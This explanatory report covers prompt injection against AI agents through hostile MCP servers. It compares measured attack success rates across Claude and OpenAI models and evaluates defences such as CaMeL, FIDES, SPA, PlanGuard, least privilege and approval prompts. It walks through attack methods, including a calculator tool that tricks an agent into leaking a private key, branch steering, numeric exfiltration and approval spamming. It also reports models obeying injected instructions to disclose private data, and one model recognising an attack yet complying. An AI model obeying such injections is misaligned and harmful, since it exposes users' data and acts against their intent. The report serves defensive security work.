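OpenAI and Anthropic report different scores for Sol, so their tests can't have been identical. OpenAI's used 1,810 attacks from Gray Swan's public competitions in early 2026, covering coding, computer use and tool use. Opus 5 still looks more resistant than Astra, because Astra's rate is more than four times as high, whereas OpenAI's rate for Sol is only 1.35 times Anthropic's. But given the differences between the tests, it would be too precise to call Opus 5 four times as resistant.

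The newer Claude Opus 5.5 performed about as well as Opus 5 or better on every prompt injection test in Anthropic's September 2026 system card. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) describes it as more resistant overall. Opus 5's scores are therefore a reasonable, slightly pessimistic estimate of how Opus 5.5 would do on the same tests.

Repeated attempts make an attack much more likely to succeed. A single attempt against Opus 5 succeeded 0.2% of the time. Fifteen independent attempts at that rate would succeed about 3.0% of the time ($1 - 0.998^{15} \approx 0.030$), close to the measured 2.0%. The same formula fits poorly for an older result, in which Claude Opus 4.6 operated a computer through its graphical interface. One attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards, according to VentureBeat, so ten independent attempts should have succeeded about 86% of the time,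 but the measured rate was 78.6% even after 200 attempts. Some scenarios were evidently much harder to attack than others, even with many attempts.

Developers also add safeguards outside the model, and Anthropic has published results with and without them. The first row comes from Anthropic's post on browser agents, and the figures for Opus 4.8 come from VentureBeat.

| Model and setting | Measure | Model alone | With safeguards |
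|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, browser | Share of attacks that succeeded | 8.0% | 1.4% |
| Opus 4.6, graphical interface | At least one success in 200 attempts | 78.6% | 57.1% |
| Opus 4.8, browser | Success per attempt | 31.5% | 0.5% |

The rows come from different tests, so they don't show that Opus became easier to attack. Anthropic explains that in the test of Opus 4.5, an automated attacker could make 100 attempts in each environment, combining techniques already known to work. A buyer who saw only the 0.5% for Opus 4.8 might credit the model with protection that came mostly from the surrounding software, which may be missing when another company builds an agent on the same model. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that by July 2026, attacks on Opus 5 as a browser agent in Anthropic's own software succeeded in none of 129 scenarios.

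OpenAI's latest published tests, from late September 2026, cover "dots", always-on agents that run on Astra. In 100 simulations, each agent received 500 emails, including 166 attacks written by GPT-Red. In a second test, GPT-Red repeatedly revised a single email, using the agent's responses and tool calls as feedback, for a total of 2,638 valid attempts across 100 series. OpenAI recorded no successes in either test. Attempts within a series resemble one another, so it is safer to treat the second result as zero successes in 100 series, which is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3% per series. GPT-Red saw more of the agent's behaviour than a hostile MCP server normally would, but it attacked through emails and didn't control the replies to the agent's tool calls.

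### Can training give a guarantee?

Training doesn't guarantee that a model will disregard injected instructions, and OpenAI doesn't claim that it does. Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI says prompt injections that can trick AI browsers like ChatGPT Atlas*, reports the company's view that prompt injection may never be fully "solved", and cites experts who call the risk "a feature not a bug". Chrome's guidance on WebMCP agents is similarly cautious because language models are probabilistic. The disagreement is mostly about whether training can make successful attacks rare enough to tolerate.

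Optimists can point to rapid progress. In one OpenAI test, designed to provoke failures, an agent found a message board with instructions to disclose private information or approve improper access. Sol followed them in 52% of runs and Astra in none. Training also protects the agent regardless of which server sends the hostile text, and it doesn't require a schema for each tool or a person to review alarms. OpenAI reports that most of the attacks it knows of against ChatGPT fail because safety training makes the agent refuse. Companies already rely on employees who sometimes fall for scams, so it may be unfair to expect perfect resistance from software.

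The sceptics are right that a low average attack success rate is weaker protection than a rule. A database that denies a user access to a file will do so every time unless the software has a bug, whereas a model may obey an injected instruction if it is reworded, and an attacker can keep trying new wordings. Even at Astra's rate of 0.21%, the hostile server with 10,000 users in the earlier example would cause 21 hijacks. The transcripts from Claude Sonnet 5 also showed that an agent can recognise an attack and still comply with it.

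How much the failure rate matters depends on what the agent can do. A rate of 0.2% may be tolerable for an agent that summarises public web pages and has no access to private data, but with the same rate it would be reckless to rely on training alone to protect an agent that can empty a bank account.

OpenAI's stated position is closer to the sceptics' than you might expect from its figures. It expects a "maximally intelligent" model to resist manipulation better than a person would, but adds that using such a model isn't always feasible or affordable. In the meantime, it recommends treating the agent like a customer service worker who can issue refunds. The worker's employer trains them to recognise dishonest customers, expects some of those customers to succeed anyway, and uses a separate system to limit how much any one customer can receive.

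## Limiting what a hijacked agent can do

A hijacked model can act only through tool calls, which the host can refuse to run. Rostamzadeh and colleagues describe the host as the last place where a program can control a call before it takes effect.

In Kosman's calculator attack, the agent asked an honest server for the user's private key in step 3, received it in step 4 and passed it to the calculator in step 5. The table shows where different measures would stop the theft.

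| Measure | Attack stops at | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Write the whole plan before any tool replies | Step 3 | The planning model never sees the reply |
| Track who may read each piece of data | Step 5 | Someone has marked the key as private and the calculator as an outsider |
| Compare each call with the user's request | Step 3 | Adding two numbers doesn't appear to need a file |
| Run the calculator in a separate agent | Step 3 | That agent has no file-reading tool |
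| Restrict the file server to certain folders | Step 4 | The key is in none of them |
| Restrict what the calculator may receive | Step 5 | The client removes the side note |
| Ask the user | Step 3 or 5 | The prompt shows the file path or the full arguments, and the user reads them |

### Two parts of the lethal trifecta in one server

An attacker can steal data through an agent only if the agent has access to private data, reads untrusted content and has a way to send data out, a combination Willison calls the "lethal trifecta". A user can prevent the theft by removing any one of the three. In the GitHub attack, stopping the agent from writing anything in public would have been enough.

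A hostile server supplies both the malicious instructions and a way to send data out, so blocking the agent's other routes to the internet doesn't help much. The user has to keep private data away from the agent, or at least keep it from reaching the server.

The trifecta describes only data theft. An agent can also do harm by deleting files or booking an unwanted hotel, so an agent with no private data to steal may still need limits on what it can change.

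### Writing the plan before reading the replies

CaMeL, a design that researchers at Google DeepMind and elsewhere published in 2025, separates planning from reading. Suppose a user asks an agent to look up the temperature in New York and email it to a colleague, Maria. Following the account by Girrens and Wang (2026), in *SPA*, CaMeL would handle the request roughly like this:

1. A "privileged" model reads the user's request and writes a short program that calls the weather tool, extracts the temperature and emails it to Maria. This model never sees what the tools return.
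2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It calls the weather server and stores the reply in a variable.
3. A "quarantined" model reads the reply and extracts the temperature. It has no tools, so it can't act on an instruction in the reply, though it may extract the wrong value.
4. The interpreter keeps a record of where each value came from and who may receive it.
5. Before each call, the interpreter checks these records against a policy for that tool. The policy for email might require the recipient's address to come from the user.
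6. If the call complies, the interpreter sends the email.

If the weather server's reply contains an instruction to forward the user's mailbox, nothing happens, because the program has no line that forwards mail. In Kosman's calculator example, the program would call the calculator to add 2 and 3 and then display the result. The interpreter would treat the request for the private key as that result, so the user would probably see a strange message instead of the answer.

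### What a hostile server still controls

CaMeL fixes which calls can run and in what order, but the server still controls the values it returns. Girrens and Wang give the example of an invoice that lists an attacker's bank account. A plan to read the invoice and pay it will pay the attacker, without any added steps, unless a policy forbids payments to accounts taken from an invoice.

False values can also affect which steps of a plan the agent carries out. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapted CaMeL to agents that operate a computer through its screen. Their plans had to cover many situations in advance and averaged about 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with about 5 and 4 for the AgentDojo benchmark. A fake cookie pop-up in an advert could lead the agent to an attacker's site by triggering a branch meant for closing real pop-ups. Foerster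 and colleagues call this "branch steering". They left out CaMeL's data policies because the meaning of a click depends on what is on the screen. An MCP server could steer a plan much more simply. If the plan is to cancel a restaurant booking in case of rain, a weather server can make the agent cancel or keep the booking by returning a false forecast.

The server also receives every argument the plan sends it. A hostile travel server that needs a passport number for a booking gets it without injecting anything. A policy could withhold the number, but then the agent couldn't book the flight.

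Tool descriptions are another weakness, because the server writes them and the planner normally reads them. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma et al., 2026) says that CaMeL's threat model assumes the tools are trustworthy and only some of the data they fetch is hostile. CaMeL was therefore not designed to stop a malicious MCP server, though much of its protection should still apply.

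SPA, Girrens and Wang's own system, assumes that an attacker may control a tool's description, code and replies. It writes one complete plan per request and checks the whole plan before anything runs. In an optional mode, the planner doesn't see the installed tools. Instead, a model invents descriptions of the tools the request seems to need, and a later step matches these with real ones. The matching failed in about 75% of test runs, so this mode is far from practical with the small model tested, gpt-5.4-nano.

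*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) uses machine-checked proofs to study a simple rule. Once the agent first reads untrusted text, it permanently loses every tool that an injection could misuse. The proof shows that this is sufficient against injections that ask for one call on a schedule fixed in advance. It doesn't cover a tool whose reply depends on the call, which is normal for a hostile server. Even the reply from Kosman's simple calculator depended on the side note.

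### The cost of a fixed plan

Kolluri and colleagues, citing the original papers on CaMeL and on FIDES, a related system from Microsoft, report that defences of this kind have reduced task completion on AgentDojo by up to 30%. The loss was larger in a later test reported in *AutoDojo* (2026), where an agent running on Gemini 2.5 Flash completed 63.2% of tasks with no defence and 28.1% with CaMeL. CaMeL also cut the success rate of the benchmark's fixed attacks from 50.4% to 0.3%. These results come from one fairly old model, and a stronger planner might lose fewer tasks.

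With fixed plans alone, SPA let through four attacks in 949 attack runs (0.4%). Adding checks on the flow of data stopped those four, but reduced the share of tasks completed when there was no attack from 53.0% to 29.0%. That is a very poor trade-off on this benchmark, AgentDojo, which mostly plants instructions that fixed plans already stop. The checks may be more worthwhile against a hostile server, which can also supply the false values they are meant to catch, such as the attacker's bank account.

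Most of the lost tasks failed because SPA blocked a tool's output from reaching a sensitive action. Users often want an agent to use a tool's output this way, for instance when they ask it to pay an invoice. Girrens and Wang suggest that future systems could recover some of these tasks by labelling individual fields, or by raising a value's trust level after an explicit check.

*Twin Agent* (2026) points out that a plan written in advance also can't use information that appears only during the task, unless the system allows some feedback to the planner. SPA ends the task after any tool failure, so an attacker can't use false errors to manipulate the agent, but the agent also can't read a real error and try again.

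### Labels for trust and privacy

FIDES, which Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, describe, lets the model keep planning as it goes. It attaches two labels to all data. An integrity label marks the data as trusted or untrusted, and a confidentiality label lists the people who may read it. When the agent combines two pieces of data, the result is untrusted if either piece was. Its permitted readers are those allowed to read both:

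$$\text{readers}(z) = \text{readers}(x) \cap \text{readers}(y)$$

If Ann, Bob and Carol may read one document, and Bob, Carol and Dan may read another, only Bob and Carol may read a summary of both.

The host uses the labels to enforce rules such as these:

- The agent may take a consequential action, such as a payment, only if no untrusted data influenced it.
- The agent may send data only to people on its list of permitted readers.

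A single untrusted web page in the model's context would soon block most useful actions, so FIDES hides untrusted results in variables. The model sees only a variable's name, which it can pass to a tool or use to query a quarantined model about the contents. It can also read the contents directly, but then its whole context counts as untrusted and much stricter rules apply.

With Kosman's calculator, the model would at first see a variable name instead of the request for the key. If it opened the variable, it could still follow the request and read the key, because reading a file isn't a consequential action. But it couldn't send the key to the calculator, because the calculator's operator isn't a permitted reader.

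This works only if whoever sets up the agent has recorded that a call to the calculator sends data to an outsider, which is easy to overlook. For example, *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (2026) divides tools into those that can bring in an injection, such as one that reads files or web pages, and those that an attacker wants to trigger, such as one that sends email. The division makes sense under the paper's assumption that the tools' own code is trustworthy. But every tool on a remote hostile server belongs in both groups, including one that adds numbers.

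MCP offers little help with this. According to *Attested Tool-Server Admission* (2026), the protocol has no field for how sensitive the data sent to a server may be, and no check by the host before it sends data. A hostile server could lie in such a field, so the user's side would have to keep its own list or rely on a third party that vouches for servers.

A server that remembers earlier calls creates another difficulty. According to *Signed, Sealed, Leaked* (2026), CaMeL labels a reply using the tool's identity and the current call's arguments, with no record of earlier calls. If a local text formatter receives a private contract and later formats a public announcement, it could hide part of the contract in the announcement, and the label wouldn't reveal this. The cautious solution is to assume the worst about every reply. In a small test with a remote tool, this approach blocked all three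 attempts to publish something harmless, while labels based on each call blocked only one.

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. Attacks succeeded 152 times against an ordinary agent, 21 times against FIDES with its rules switched off, and never with the rules on, so hiding text from the model wasn't enough without the rules. The next table shows the share of tasks each agent completed when there was no attack.

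| Agent | Office work | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no rules | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Ordinary agent with labels and rules | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES with rules | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

Hiding untrusted text in variables recovered many of the tasks that the rules alone would have blocked, except in travel. Some of the remaining failures were intended, because many banking tasks ask the agent to follow instructions in a file, which the rules are meant to prevent. Other failures occurred because GPT-4o mishandled the variables. Using OpenAI's o1 model instead raised the travel score to 68%.

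FIDES can make an exception for very short answers. A policy may let a yes or no extracted from untrusted text influence an action, because one bit can't contain an instruction. This seems reasonable for a stranger's email but is weaker protection against a hostile server, because the attacker may only need the agent to get a false "yes" when it checks whether a bill is due.

### Rules for individual calls

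A client or gateway can also check calls without changing how the agent plans. Progent, one such system, permits only the calls that a least-privilege policy allows. In the *AutoDojo* test with Gemini 2.5 Flash, it reduced the success rate of fixed attacks from 50.4% to 1.5%. The share of tasks the agent completed fell from 63.2% to 57.9%, a much smaller loss than with CaMeL.

*INFUSE* (2026) got much worse results when it adapted both systems to agents that work through a command line. Progent reduced task completion by 64% to 75% in relative terms on three of the four models for which this was measured. The CaMeL-style version barely changed the attack success rate. *INFUSE* limits these conclusions to its own adaptations of the two systems. They are still a useful warning, because a single command-line tool can do almost anything. A rule that allows or forbids the whole tool will therefore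 be either too loose or too strict. It is easier to write rules for MCP tools that have one narrow purpose.

Somebody has to write the rules, and a user who wants a quick answer won't. *PlanGuard* (2026) generates them from the request:

1. A separate planner, which sees only the user's request and the tool definitions, lists the calls it expects.
2. When the real agent makes a call, PlanGuard compares it with the list.
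3. If the tool isn't on the list, PlanGuard blocks the call.
4. If the tool is on the list but the arguments differ, another model judges whether the difference matters. It might let through "lastweek" in place of "last_week", for instance.

This should stop Kosman's agent in step 3, because a planner asked to add 2 and 3 is unlikely to predict a file read. But the planner reads tool definitions, so an attacker could lead it to predict one by writing in the calculator's description that the tool loads settings from a file. An agent that has to work out its next step during the task will also make calls that the planner did not predict.

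### Separate agents and narrower permissions

A host can give an untrusted server its own agent. For example, the main agent could ask a second agent, whose only tool is the calculator, to add 2 and 3. If the calculator's reply hijacks the second agent, that agent can't read files or search a mailbox. Maloyan and Namiot's attacks succeeded more often as more servers shared an agent, which gives some support to this approach, although they did not test separation.

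The second agent's answer also needs a limit, because a free-text report could carry the hostile instruction into the main agent's context. A number is fairly safe to pass back. Separation also suits some tasks much better than others. A booking agent, for example, can do little without access to the user's calendar, passport or payment card.

Restricting an agent's permissions reduces the harm even when everything shares one context. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Model Context Protocol (MCP) Security* (2026), written by contributors from companies including Google, IBM and Anthropic, recommends removing write access where an agent only needs to read, and using access tokens that expire quickly. It also recommends tools with one clear purpose, such as a tool that runs a prepared database query rather than any query. It cites a demonstration in which text in a support ticket caused tools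 such as Cursor to expose private database tables through a server with far more access than the task required.

The Coalition for Secure AI recommends a sandbox for servers that run on the user's machine, and warns that an ordinary software container isn't a strong security boundary. A sandbox matters most against a hostile local server that steals files with its own code instead of using injection. It doesn't stop the agent from fetching a file through a different server, so the file server needs its own restriction, for example to one project folder.

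This version of the paper, which its governing board approved on 8 January 2026, covers the protocol only up to the November 2025 specification. It describes each connection as a "dedicated, stateful session", which is no longer true in the July 2026 specification. The advice on permissions and sandboxes remains sound because it doesn't depend on sessions. Readers will need another source for newer features such as the input-required result.

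### Limits on what leaves

The calculator needs only two numbers, so a client that sent those and dropped everything else would have stopped Kosman's attack at step 5, even with the key already in the context. The server writes the official schema for its arguments, as it does for its replies, so the user's side has to supply a stricter one. Searching arguments for text that looks like a key is less reliable, because a hijacked agent can encode the key first.

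An agent can leak a secret through a tool that accepts only numbers if it makes enough calls. Two whole numbers from 0 to 999 have a million combinations, so each call can carry about 20 bits of information. An SSH key of the common Ed25519 type depends on a 256-bit secret, which would fit in 13 calls. An attacker would have to persuade the model to encode the secret as numbers, which seems harder than getting it to paste a file into a note. Limiting the agent to two or three calls for a simple sum would prevent this leak.

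FIDES has a similar gap. It controls the data the agent sends directly, but not what an observer can infer from which tools the agent calls. Costa and colleagues acknowledge this, but consider a stricter guarantee impractical because it would forbid too many ordinary calls.

Cutting off network access helps only with local servers. SPA can run a tool in a container with no network and a read-only file system, so the tool's replies are its only way to pass on data it receives. A remote server already has the data by the time it replies.

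### Asking the user

Asking the user to confirm tool calls requires no labels or policies, and many agents already do it. In Visual Studio Code, GitHub Copilot runs read-only calls automatically and asks before others, according to Kolluri and colleagues. The best time to stop Kosman's attack is step 3, when the agent fetches the private key, but an agent that follows this rule would probably make that call without asking, because it is a read.

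The Coalition for Secure AI lists approval fatigue as a threat, meaning that users who are asked to approve too many calls start approving them without looking. Kolluri and colleagues say the same and cite older research on security warnings. Invariant also reports that many users choose "always allow", which is consistent with fatigue. None of them measured how often tired users of an AI agent approve a harmful call, so the size of the problem is uncertain.

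There is better evidence on the number of approval prompts. On simulated GitLab pages, an ordinary browser agent needed an average of about three approvals to post a comment or upvote a post. On AgentDojo, Kolluri and colleagues counted the approvals that different agents running OpenAI's o3-mini needed for the tasks they completed. An ordinary agent that asks before every consequential action needed about 48 in total. Asking only when a call broke a labelling rule reduced this to 32, and FIDES reduced it to 19.

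Their own agent, PRUDENTIA, builds on FIDES by telling the model what the rules are, so that it can plan around them. These are the shares of tasks that each agent completed with no approvals at all:

| Agent (o3-mini) | Tasks completed without asking |
|---|---|
| Ordinary agent | 24.3% |
| Ordinary agent with labels and rules | 35.5% |
| FIDES | 50.1% |
| PRUDENTIA | 59.1% |

Earlier studies of such defences compared a protected agent that never asks for help with an unprotected one that can take any action without permission. Few companies would let an agent make payments that way. When the unprotected agent has to ask for permission, an agent protected by labels can do more by itself, so the defences look less restrictive.

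PRUDENTIA can also ask the user to endorse a piece of text instead of approving each call separately. If a harmless email lists ten tasks, one endorsement replaces ten approval prompts. Endorsement is riskier when the text comes from a hostile server, because a user who endorses the reply after a quick look approves every instruction in it, including any near the end. Separate prompts are tedious, but each one gives the user a chance to notice something odd.

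A hijacked agent may keep asking for approval after the user refuses a call. *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* covers this attack, "approval spamming". A well-designed host would record the refusal and block the same call for the rest of the task.

The Coalition for Secure AI suggests two ways to keep confirmation in place. A company can lock the host's settings so that employees can't turn off confirmation prompts, or the server can use elicitation to ask the user to confirm an action. Only the locked settings help against a malicious server, because an attacker who controls the server has no reason to make it ask. The Coalition also advises against relying on the user alone, because people may not understand what a prompt implies.

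Approval prompts are probably most useful when they are rare and specific. Kolluri and colleagues suggest that a prompt could show the data's labels and origin, which the attacker can't alter. Most people would approve a request to add 2 and 3, but they would be much more likely to refuse if the host showed that the calculator would receive their private SSH key.
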